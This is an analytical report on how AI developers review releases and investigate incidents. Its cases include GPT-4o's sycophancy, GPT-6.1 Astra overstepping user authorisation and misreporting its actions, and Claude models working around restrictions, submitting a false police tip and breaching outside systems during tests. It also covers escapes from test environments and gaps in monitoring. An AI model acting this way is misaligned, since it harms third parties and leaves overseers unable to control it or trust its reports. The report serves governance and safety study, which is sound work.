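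OpenAI uses both kinds of baseline. Its High threshold for biology compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so the comparison does not shift as new models come out. But OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. It must first confirm what the rival did, conclude that lowering them would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

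These conditions are stricter than a promise to match competitors, but they still allow the least careful company to influence the others. If one developer has almost no safeguards, OpenAI could satisfy the last condition with weak ones. The condition on overall risk would then have to prevent a large reduction in safeguards, but that condition doesn't define "meaningfully".

SaferAI finds the problem in Meta's threshold. Meta stops development if its safeguards fail, but only for a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Once another company offers the same ability, Meta's model may no longer qualify, even though it is just as dangerous.

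Anthropic gives a different reason for taking competitors into account. It writes that if one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research. Its earlier policy committed it to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did, though SaferAI notes that this policy also had a clause about competitors. In its current policy, Anthropic does not commit to following its industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't.

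GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research centre, concludes that honesty about such limits is better than promises a company would not keep, but warns that other firms could use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. The Future of Life Institute is more critical. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally, and one reviewer called the result a "moving goalpost". A company can still pause without having promised to, and Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported that Anthropic did so in November 2026.

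Anthropic's argument is a reason for governments to set common rules, and Anthropic itself favours outside bodies that would judge every leading developer's safety arguments. The argument is a weaker reason to leave absolute risk out of a release review. A team could record both the absolute risk and the share its model adds. An executive who approves a release because rivals have done worse would then have to sign a page that shows both.

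### Safety cases and hazards nobody has listed

Developers increasingly want to justify their decisions with safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says companies should have structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration because each new level of capability adds complexity, making it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

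Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* has much of the structure of a safety case. It presents its argument about misalignment as numbered claims, many of which include a probability in words. One claim is that severe, pervasive, undetected misalignment is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support it. Past models and the alignment assessment each make such misalignment "unlikely", while the actual training process and experiments with deliberately hostile training each make it "somewhat unlikely".

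The conclusion is therefore stronger than any of the claims beneath it, which can be valid if the claims rest on separate evidence. Suppose a reader starts by giving hidden misalignment a 50% chance, and that each "unlikely" claim alone would reduce this to 20% and each "somewhat unlikely" claim to 35%. Together, the four pieces of evidence reduce it to about 2% if they are independent, but only to about 20% if they all repeat the same evidence. One limitation Anthropic lists in the report is that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. A model that behaved well only during tests could distort several lines of evidence at once.

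An advantage of verbal risk ratings is that a company can revise them openly. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised one of its ratings from "very low" to "low" after security incidents. But a reader can't tell from these words whether the estimated risk rose slightly or tenfold.

More fundamentally, a safety case can address only the hazards its writers thought of. Anthropic includes a separate claim that its threat modelling is sufficient, which at least lets reviewers challenge that assumption, but such a claim is much harder to test than a filter. None of the companies whose frameworks SaferAI graded committed to a process for discovering new risks, though Amazon and G42 suggested that adversarial testing might reveal some, and NVIDIA mentioned testing for "emerging risks".

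A company could roughly estimate how many hazards it has missed by having two teams list hazards separately and comparing the lists. Ecologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. Suppose one team finds 30 hazards, the other finds 24, and 18 appear on both lists, so together they have found 36. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60%, which suggests that its 24 hazards are about 60% of the total. That would put the total at about 40, with four still missing. This estimate will usually be too low, because people with similar training tend to think of the same hazards and miss the same ones. For example, two teams of cybersecurity engineers could produce nearly identical lists that both omit a danger a biologist would spot immediately.

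Limits on what a model can do offer some protection against causes of failure that nobody has listed. If a bank rejects every payment above $10,000 from an AI agent, the cap holds whether the agent fell for a forged invoice, misread a decimal point or failed in a way nobody has seen before. A reviewer can therefore mark the scale of possible harm without knowing its cause. But a limit covers only the permission it restricts, so the payment cap would not stop the agent from emailing the customer file to a stranger.

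## Cases in which a release was approved, withdrawn or held back

A safety framework describes how a company intends to make decisions, but its actual decisions can differ. OpenAI released an update to its GPT-4o model in April 2025 and withdrew it within days. In September 2026 it shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Two months later Anthropic delayed its next model before training had begun. Both companies explained these decisions mostly in words and left out a good deal.

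### GPT-4o: good test results and a vague doubt

The April update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the evidence reviewers had before the launch.

Automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with everyone else's, the people who tried the update seemed to like it. Expert testers also talked to the model. None explicitly reported sycophancy, but some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

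OpenAI had to decide whether those remarks alone were enough reason to hold back the update. It launched the update, citing the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call". In its account, OpenAI does not name the person or group that decided.

OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday it could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

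A larger A/B test would probably not have helped, because the test measured whether people liked the answers. People often like flattery, so the fault could raise the score. OpenAI had also trained the update on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, then used the same kind of ratings to judge it. Training and testing therefore shared a weakness, like the three invoice safeguards that all relied on the supplier's mailbox. The testers' impressions were more useful evidence than they seemed because they did not depend on users' approval.

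OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while but had no launch test for it. A heat map that gives missing evidence the worst mark would have shown this gap if sycophancy had its own row. The need for that row is easier to see in hindsight, because a team could list dozens of unwelcome behaviours, and most would probably have no test either.

The company promised to treat deception, unreliability, personality problems and hallucination (stating invented facts) as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It had previously used its tests of deception and hallucination more to track progress than to block launches. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, offer some users an optional early trial, and publish known limitations with each update, however small.

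The account does not include how many testers had doubts, how large the A/B test was, or how many users acted on bad advice. It also leaves out how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out fine. A reviewer would need to know this to decide how seriously to take the next warning.

### GPT-6.1 Astra: worse than its predecessor

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026 and two more models, Sol and Luna, a few weeks later (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026). The next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October (The News International, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*, 2026). On 28 September, the day before its annual developer conference, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model (AFP, *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release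 Over Safety Concerns*, 2026).

The evidence came from internal alignment tests. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, named two tests on which the model did worse than its predecessor. One measured whether it stayed within what the user had authorised, and the other whether it told the user accurately what it had done. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, quotes OpenAI's summary that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

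These two faults are more dangerous together. If an agent exceeds its authority but reports this honestly, its user can step in. If it also misreports its actions, the user loses the easiest way of finding out. The extra-test rule in the invented heat map for the email-and-payments agent targets a similar combination.

"Worse than its predecessor" is an ordinal finding, which would be true whether the model overstepped in two tasks per thousand instead of one or in 200 instead of ten. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* (2026), the complexity scientist Andrea Baronchelli supported the decision but noted that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Fazl Barez of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative said OpenAI had not publicly explained what the two tests covered.

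A rule against getting worse also has to allow for chance. Suppose a new model behaves exactly as well as the old one, but random variation gives it a 50% chance of scoring lower on any given test. If the tests are independent, it would score lower on both of two tests 25% of the time, and on at least one of ten tests 99.9% of the time. A company that blocked every model with any lower score would hardly ever release one, so someone has to decide beforehand how large a drop counts.

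It is unclear which written rule the model broke. Neither failed test clearly falls under any of the three dangers that OpenAI's main framework tracks. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised that deception could block a launch, and the decision is consistent with that promise. The promise may be why the company acted, but the public statements do not establish this.

OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November (Zvi Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026). Barez had warned in September that training a model to do better on the tests it failed might not fix the underlying problem. A convincing check would use new tasks, written by people who had never seen the failed tests, and report how often each version overstepped.

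### Anthropic's pause before training

News reports differ on what Anthropic paused on 30 November 2026. Eadicicco described a pause in the general release of new advanced models, and *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) listed "pausing model launches" among the company's voluntary measures. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) described a delay in training.

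According to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, Anthropic moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January. Models already on sale stayed available, and the company continued its smaller-scale research. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected that research to make up some of the lost time, but far from all of it.

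Nobody could test the model because it did not exist yet, so the case for waiting concerned how well the company could protect the model's weights from theft and how well it could align the model. Lotz reports that Amodei ruled out a security incident, or a credible concern about one, as the reason for waiting. This reasoning is close to that of a structural heat map, where a weak safeguard can justify a delay without an estimate of how soon someone will exploit it.

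Anthropic planned to fix vulnerabilities, build highly restricted computing clusters for sensitive models, clean its training data and replace outside software with its own, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026). *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others.

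The pause could last beyond January if "we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress", as quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). That leaves Anthropic to judge when the pause should end. The company set more specific conditions earlier in the year, when it paused some training after incidents with its model Claude. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Axios, 2026) reports that each team reassigned to security work had to meet set exit criteria before returning to its old job. Anthropic could set similar, simple criteria for January. For example, it could require outside specialists to spend a month trying to steal a dummy set of weights, and begin training only if they failed.

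Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) welcomed the essay as a step in the right direction but argued that getting the risk very low would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. They could both be right, since Amodei was measuring the delay against competitors and Lifland against the difficulty of the problem.

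### Three cases out of many

These cases became public because a company withdrew or withheld a release, so they are not a random sample. Companies rarely announce launches that went ahead despite a tester's doubts and turned out well.

Warnings can look more reliable than they are when the public hears only about the releases that went wrong. Suppose testers have vague doubts about 20 of a company's updates, and two turn out badly. If the public hears only about those two, the testers seem to have been right every time, although they were right 10% of the time.

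The cases also cannot show that holding a model back prevented harm. GPT-6.1 Astra never reached the public, and Anthropic's next model had not been trained, so there is no outcome to compare. Two of the three decisions come from one company, and most of the details come from the companies themselves. No published account describes reviewers using a structural heat map, so the cases are not evidence that one would have improved the decisions.

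These cases show that a vague warning can be right when every number looks good, and that a company can cancel a launch without publishing a probability of harm.

### Checks before a model leaves the building

A company can keep using a model it decides not to release. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that it had no plans to release a system it called Model 2, though staff used it "heavily" for coding, agent work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). A review that begins shortly before public launch would miss this internal use.

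OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) sets out protections for each stage of a model's life. The last column below gives example questions a reviewer could ask.

| Stage | OpenAI's main protection | A reviewer's question |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Contain the model in a sandbox, a closed computing environment | Can the model reach anything outside? |
| Internal deployment | Test alignment and monitor behaviour closely | Does it stay within its tasks when it has real access? |
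| External deployment | Protect against misuse and misalignment at scale | Do the safeguards hold against many determined users? |

*OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, describes some of OpenAI's safeguards for models in development. OpenAI trains models in environments with no internet connection, and the work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway. For research workloads, the company can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order.

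Whether 35 seconds is fast enough depends on what the model can access. An agent that takes one action a second could take 35 more before it stopped, and a thousand such agents could take 35,000. That may not matter in a sealed sandbox. If the agents could send bank transfers, 35 seconds would be far too slow, and a reviewer should give autonomy the worst mark despite the stop button. The 35-second limit is also counted from the order to stop, so it excludes the time someone needs to notice the problem.

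Staged checks give reviewers several chances to act while mistakes are still easy to fix. The alignment tests that GPT-6.1 Astra failed would ideally come before staff connect a model to their own files, since an agent that exceeds its authority can do damage inside a company too. The disadvantage is that checks take computing power and time. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's newer monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%, and OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

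### One number or several features

On 30 November, the day of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would change as safety improves, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards are adequate before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

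Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage piece by piece and gives a probability to each possible next piece. If the pieces that actually come next had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

perplexity = 1 / (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(1/*n*)

Suppose a passage has two pieces, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125. The product is 0.0625 and its square root is 0.25. Perplexity is the reciprocal of that, which is 4. The model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely pieces each time. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

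A single number has advantages for an agreement between competitors because everyone can see whether a model has exceeded the limit. With a profile of six features, many pairs of models can't be ranked, and negotiators can dispute each feature.

Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A developer near the limit could stop improving its model's predictions and reward it for completing tasks, which could make the model a much better hacker while barely changing its perplexity.

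Even honest companies would need to agree on a unit of measurement and a common text. Models divide text into pieces differently. Suppose two models give a passage the same probability, 1 in 2²⁰⁰, but one divides it into 100 pieces and the other into 125. Their perplexities are 2² = 4 and 2^1.6 ≈ 3.0, although they predicted the passage equally well. Measuring per character would fix this. If the common text were public, it could end up in training data and make a model look better at prediction than it is. An independent body could keep the text secret and run the test.

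Perplexity would probably not have helped in either of OpenAI's cases. The GPT-4o update changed the later stages of training, in which the developer shapes an existing base model's behaviour, so checking the base model's perplexity against a limit would not have detected the change. GPT-6.1 Astra fell short on obedience and honesty, whereas perplexity measures skill at prediction. Reviewers could at least have recorded that problem in a profile with separate entries for authorised scope and accurate reporting.

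Under Altman and Brockman's proposal, OpenAI would use perplexity alongside other tests to judge when a model reaches a threshold, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The first safety check would focus on how well people can monitor the model. The proposal does not specify where the threshold lies or how a developer would pass the check. It is sensible to use an easily compared number to trigger a review and a profile to guide the decision. Kaplan's objections still matter, because a company that games the trigger could postpone the review.

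### Who can block a release

In all three cases, the company itself made the decision. The recommendations of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group do not bind the company's leadership. Governments have so far had a smaller part in American releases. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with access approved customer by customer. Amodei now wants government agencies to have the power to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Barez also called for independent oversight, so that such choices do not depend only on a company's voluntary process.

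Inside a company, the voting rule matters as much as the reviewers' skill. Suppose three reviewers each object to 60% of seriously faulty releases and mistakenly object to 10% of safe ones. If they judge independently, different voting rules give the following results.

| Rule | Faulty releases blocked | Safe releases blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one reviewer can block | 94% | 27% |
| Two must agree | 65% | 3% |
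| All three must agree | 22% | 0.1% |

A company could combine these rules by letting any one reviewer delay a release for a week and requiring two to agree before the delay is extended. Having three reviewers helps less if they all read the same summary of the same tests.

A short delay is also a reasonable response to a warning without a number. Suppose that a week's delay costs $1 million, that a bad release costs $20 million, and that a week of targeted tests would reveal the fault if there is one. The delay is worth its cost if the warning has more than a 5% chance of being right. The reviewer only has to judge whether the chance is above 5%, and does not have to choose between 8% and 15%. In the invented record, two warnings in 20 were correct, a rate of 10%, so the delay would be worth its cost. Cancelling the release costs more and should need stronger evidence.

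GPT-4o's testers could have used such a week to describe what felt wrong, write prompts that reproduced it, and compare the answers with those of the previous version. This would have turned their vague impression into a finding that others could check.

### How commercial pressure reaches a rating

Pressure to release can affect which tests a company runs, how large a drop in scores it tolerates, and whose evidence it believes when the evidence conflicts, even if nobody falsifies a score. In the GPT-4o review, the evidence that users liked the product prevailed, and a company also has a commercial interest in users liking its product. OpenAI's account gives no sign that anyone knowingly ignored a danger.

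Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom". OpenAI argues for shared limits partly because a company that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors. Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI accepted delays in autumn 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing when this puts it at a near-term disadvantage, and sometimes does not.

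Caution can also be good for business. Nolan reports that Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after the announcement. This is weak evidence that investors reward delays, since unconfirmed rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption had circulated over the same weekend. Still, a pause does not necessarily hurt a company commercially, and a company may have commercial reasons to describe a modest delay flatteringly.

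Reviewers can easily limit some of this pressure. Before testing, they can write down which results would block the release, and they can keep the original rating on file whenever someone changes it. If a model goes from red to amber in the week before a launch, the person who approves it should be able to see whether the change reflects a new safeguard, a new test result or only different wording.

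## How incidents are assessed and fed back into reviews

The ratings a company keeps on file become useful again after an incident, because reviewers can compare them with what happened. Before release, the team had to guess whether the payment agent would pay a forged invoice. Once it has paid one, likelihood matters less, and the team can ask which features allowed the payment, which safeguard should have stopped it, and where else the company has the same combination of features and safeguards.

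The likelihood of a repeat still affects how much to spend on preventing one, but a single incident is limited evidence of that likelihood. In the earlier calculations, the company expected 0.2 forged payments a year if its three safeguards were independent and 2.1 if they shared a 1% weakness. The chance of at least one forged payment in the first year is 18% in the first case and 88% in the second, so a forged payment that year multiplies the odds of the shared weakness by about five. The team can learn more by opening the invoice. If it came from a supplier's hacked mailbox, the team has found the shared weakness.

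### Four steps after an incident

The following procedure is an illustration based on the invented heat map for the email-and-payments agent. No standard prescribes it in this form.

1. **Reconstruct the sequence.** The team uses logs to list each action, the permission behind it, the safeguards that ran and the moment someone noticed.
2. **Compare it with the original marks.** The team opens the dated version from before release and looks for marks that the event contradicts.
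3. **Correct the marks, the rules or the categories.** Which of these needs correcting depends on what went wrong.
4. **Search other products for the same pattern.** The team searches by features, such as "writes to outsiders, with no check before sending", and ignores product names.

A mark is wrong if the team rated payments as easy to reverse and the bank then refused to return the money. A rule is wrong if everyone knew there was only one safeguard but nothing required them to act on that knowledge. A category is missing if the harm came through a route that had no row or column, such as instructions hidden in an email.

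Sometimes there is nothing to correct, because a named person understood the risk and accepted it. A company that accepts 20 risks, each with a 5% chance of causing an accident in a year, should expect about one accident a year even if every review was sound.

If the team changes a definition in the third step, it has to mark its other products again before searching them, because the old marks contain the same mistake.

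### Anthropic's unintended actions on real websites

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee to reach data, and used link shorteners to evade limits in a web tool. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company describes most of the cases as "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task, it works around a restriction instead of stopping.

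In an automated test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page had a Philadelphia police form for information about an unsolved murder. The model submitted a tip saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page contained no description. Its instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), a news summary of the incident's disclosure, they "did not rule out form submissions". The tip went to spam, and no investigator received it.

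The model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic found it in its test logs on 28 September, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026), and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic took 72 days to notice the tip and another nine to tell the police.

Anthropic responded by searching its transcripts, notifying the agencies involved, changing its training, and switching off live internet access for internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works. The marks below, which Anthropic did not assign, are rough because they come from applying the invented heat map to public accounts of the false tip.

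| Column | Illustrative mark | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 3 | The model acted alone in an automated test |
| Authority | 2 | It could write to outsiders |
| Reversibility | 2 | Only the police could remove the tip |
| Detectability | 3 | Anthropic found the tip itself, but much later than a monthly check would have |
| Scale of exposure | 3 | Without evidence of an enforced limit on submissions, the worst mark applies |
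| Dependence on a single safeguard | 3 | The instructions did not cover forms, and the spam filter was not Anthropic's |

Under the map's rules, these marks would require a named owner and an extra test but would not block the function. For the extra test, the team could have put dummy tip forms, complaint forms and benefit applications on private pages and counted how many the model submitted. That would probably have exposed the gap in the instructions, though it is much easier to think of testing a police form in hindsight.

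The case also reveals a gap in the map's authority column, which gives a 2 to an agent that writes to outsiders "in the company's name". This model wrote as an invented witness, so the definition should cover messages in any name. A team might also want to give a 3 to statements made to police or courts, since these can do more damage than an email to a supplier. Even then, the function would not be blocked from release, because its reversibility mark is 2. Before changing the blocking rule to catch this case, the team should count how many harmless functions the new rule would also block.

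A correction can easily be too narrow. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that steps in when a model aggressively probes or tries to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly gets internet access. The model that wrote to the police had been given internet access deliberately and used a form open to any visitor, so such a safeguard might not have caught it.

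Anthropic says newer tooling blocked every case in the October disclosure (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*). As with the successor to GPT-6.1 Astra, a convincing check would use new cases.

### How far to search

Anthropic's search for more serious incidents shows why the fourth step should go by features. In July, the company disclosed three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the scan missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

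The company then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from outside cybersecurity. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%. Claude reviewed the flagged transcripts and found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

The scan found all four known incidents again, which is reassuring but not strong evidence that it finds nearly all incidents. A scan that missed half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time, if it caught or missed each one independently. The scan's designers also knew what those four looked like. They could better measure how often it misses incidents by having a separate team hide 100 varied, invented incidents among the transcripts and counting how many it finds.

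Rijo reports that Anthropic is now searching lower-risk transcripts, its own internal use of Claude, and training environments with internet access. Agents that customers have connected to a web browser may have the same combination of features. The agents' logs may be private, so the developer might have to describe the pattern to customers and ask them to check.

### Incident databases and hindsight

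A company can also learn from other people's failures. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm and near-harm, and the AIAAIC repository records incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. Such collections can show that a kind of failure is possible, but counting their entries does not show how often it happens. The number of reports depends on four things:

reports = tasks × incidents per task × share noticed × share published

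Suppose two companies each run a million tasks. The first has 100 incidents, and half of them become public, so the database gains 50 entries. The second has 500 incidents, but only 2% become public, so the database gains ten. The first company looks five times worse, although it had a fifth as many incidents. Voluntary reporting makes this problem worse, because a company that searches its logs and publishes what it finds will have more entries than one that doesn't search.

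Journalists also favour striking stories, so a false murder tip makes headlines around the world, while a thousand slightly wrong tax answers may never reach an incident database.

Changes over time can be just as misleading. One research collection, which takes its incidents from AIAAIC, has 346 incidents from the 18 months to October 2024 and 1,688 from the next 20 months, a more than fourfold rise in the monthly rate. Over the same periods, the number of new AI products in the collection fell from 9,688 to 755. Launches clearly didn't fall that much, so the drop must come largely from how people collected the records, which may also explain part of the rise in incidents.

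Hindsight distorts the review of a single case. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff found that people who knew how a historical episode had ended rated that ending as more likely than people who did not, even when asked to ignore the outcome. Similarly, a reviewer who has read about the police tip will think it obvious that a rule about forms was missing.

A company can reduce this effect by giving the original file to new reviewers who have not heard about the incident, along with nine files for functions that caused no trouble. If most of the new reviewers pick out the faulty function, the original reviewers probably missed something visible. If they flag seven of the ten files, the warning signs were too common to be of much use.

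### Matching old incidents to new products

The collection with those uneven totals comes from *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026), which presents a tool that suggests which past incidents matter for a new product. The collection contains 2,034 incidents and 10,443 products from Product Hunt, a website that lists new software. The language model GPT-4o described each incident and product by eight features, including the technology, the field of use and the intended users.

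GPT-4o also rated 50,000 product-incident pairs from 1 to 5 on six aspects of relevance, such as whether the product and incident were in the same field. The researchers averaged the six ratings and trained a ranking model to predict that average from shared features and similar wording. For a new product, RiskLens shows the five highest-ranked incidents. A language model then writes scenarios of how something similar could happen and suggests safeguards.

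In the main test, a language model compared RiskLens's suggestions with those of a generic alternative and preferred RiskLens's in 86.2% of cases. For products from the following 20 months, it preferred them in 85.3% of cases. Tang and colleagues also checked a sample of the model's judgements against human opinion.

The researchers then watched 21 people familiar with AI use the tool to assess a product. The participants considered a wider range of risks and made more use of past incidents to justify their judgements. Their comments led the researchers to add 13 features, including existing safeguards, failure mechanisms and vulnerable groups. The expanded version beat the generic alternative in 91.4% of comparisons, up from 86.2%, but the researchers had also revised the judging criteria, so the increase does not measure how much the tool improved.

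Because language models supplied both the training ratings and most of the verdicts, the results mainly show that RiskLens finds incidents that a language model rates as relevant, not that it predicts failures or leads to safer products. A stronger test would take products that later had an incident, give RiskLens only records from before the incident, and check whether any of its five suggestions involved the same failure.

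The original eight features would also work poorly for the search step after an incident. For example, one agent might send a false tip to the police and another might file a false insurance claim. They work in different fields and may have different users, but both submit invented statements without a check. The added features for safeguards and failure mechanisms are closer to what a structural heat map records.

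RiskLens also gives each risk initial ratings for likelihood, harmfulness and urgency, which users can change. The likelihood rating expresses how plausible a similar failure seems, not a measured frequency.

### Ranking harms by severity

In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) use incident records to decide which kinds of harm need attention first. They take AIAAIC incidents that people have labelled by type of harm and rank the harms by severity, without giving them numerical values. This suits the data because, as they note, curators of the AI Incident Database often rate the severity of the same incident differently.

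Their measure shows how concentrated the harms in a category are at particular levels of severity. Political and physical harms were the most concentrated, and the researchers conclude that these need urgent action. The ranking of categories stayed stable when they changed the order of severity, added errors to the labels and varied the number of labels.

These checks show that the ranking does not depend on a few disputed labels. They cannot correct for incidents that never reached AIAAIC, because every version of the test uses the same source. If people mainly report serious physical injuries, physical harm will look more severe than it is, even if the annotators work carefully.

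Vei and colleagues also compare their measure with the Criticality Index, an older cybersecurity method that averages severity ranks. They treat a strong correlation between the two measures as support for their own, but they also explain that each is a linear transformation of the other when both use the same ranks. In that case, the correlation follows from the algebra and adds no independent evidence.

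An average of ranks also doesn't reflect how many incidents there are. A category with ten incidents, all severe, would rank above one with 1,000 incidents, 500 of them severe. A release team could use such a ranking to choose which types of harm to discuss, but it would still have to examine how its own product could cause them.

### Reporting deadlines

California's SB 53 gives developers of the most capable models 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert the authorities if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will allow 72 hours once it takes effect. In both states, the time limit starts only when the developer learns of the incident.

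The false police tip would probably not count as a critical safety incident in either state, because the laws target much more serious harm. If it did count, the nine days between discovery and notification would have met California's 15-day limit but not New York's shorter one. Neither limit would have shortened the 72 days before discovery. To prevent such delays, a rule would also have to set a deadline for checking the logs of agents that can act on outside systems.

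A short reporting deadline gets a warning out quickly but leaves little time to reconstruct what happened. Anthropic's count of serious cybersecurity incidents rose from three to four after its first disclosure. Regulators could ask for the basic facts within 72 hours and a fuller analysis a month later, and let companies correct honest mistakes in the first report without penalty.

### The planned European investigations

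Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. They could open in December or slip to January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

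The investigations would concern the summer's cybersecurity incidents, not the police tip. OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, while Claude attacked three organisations during tests. The Commission wants to know whether the breaches affected any organisations in the EU. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Commission's AI Office sent the requests after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient. The requests cover security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

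The EU's AI Act exempts research, and both companies' incidents happened during testing, so the Act may not cover them. Stanciuc reports that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but legal experts have questioned whether the Act applies to such research. If it does, companies will have a strong reason to review a test before connecting it to the internet.

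### Checking the original review from outside

The October disclosure gives outsiders too little information to judge Anthropic's original precautions. Rijo notes that it omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed and the share of runs in which the behaviour appeared. Five incidents in 100 runs would suggest a serious fault in the model or its instructions far more strongly than five in ten million would.

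Anthropic withheld the names of most affected organisations and some details of each case, because the organisations asked it to and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons to leave out an address or a method of attack, but they do not apply to totals.

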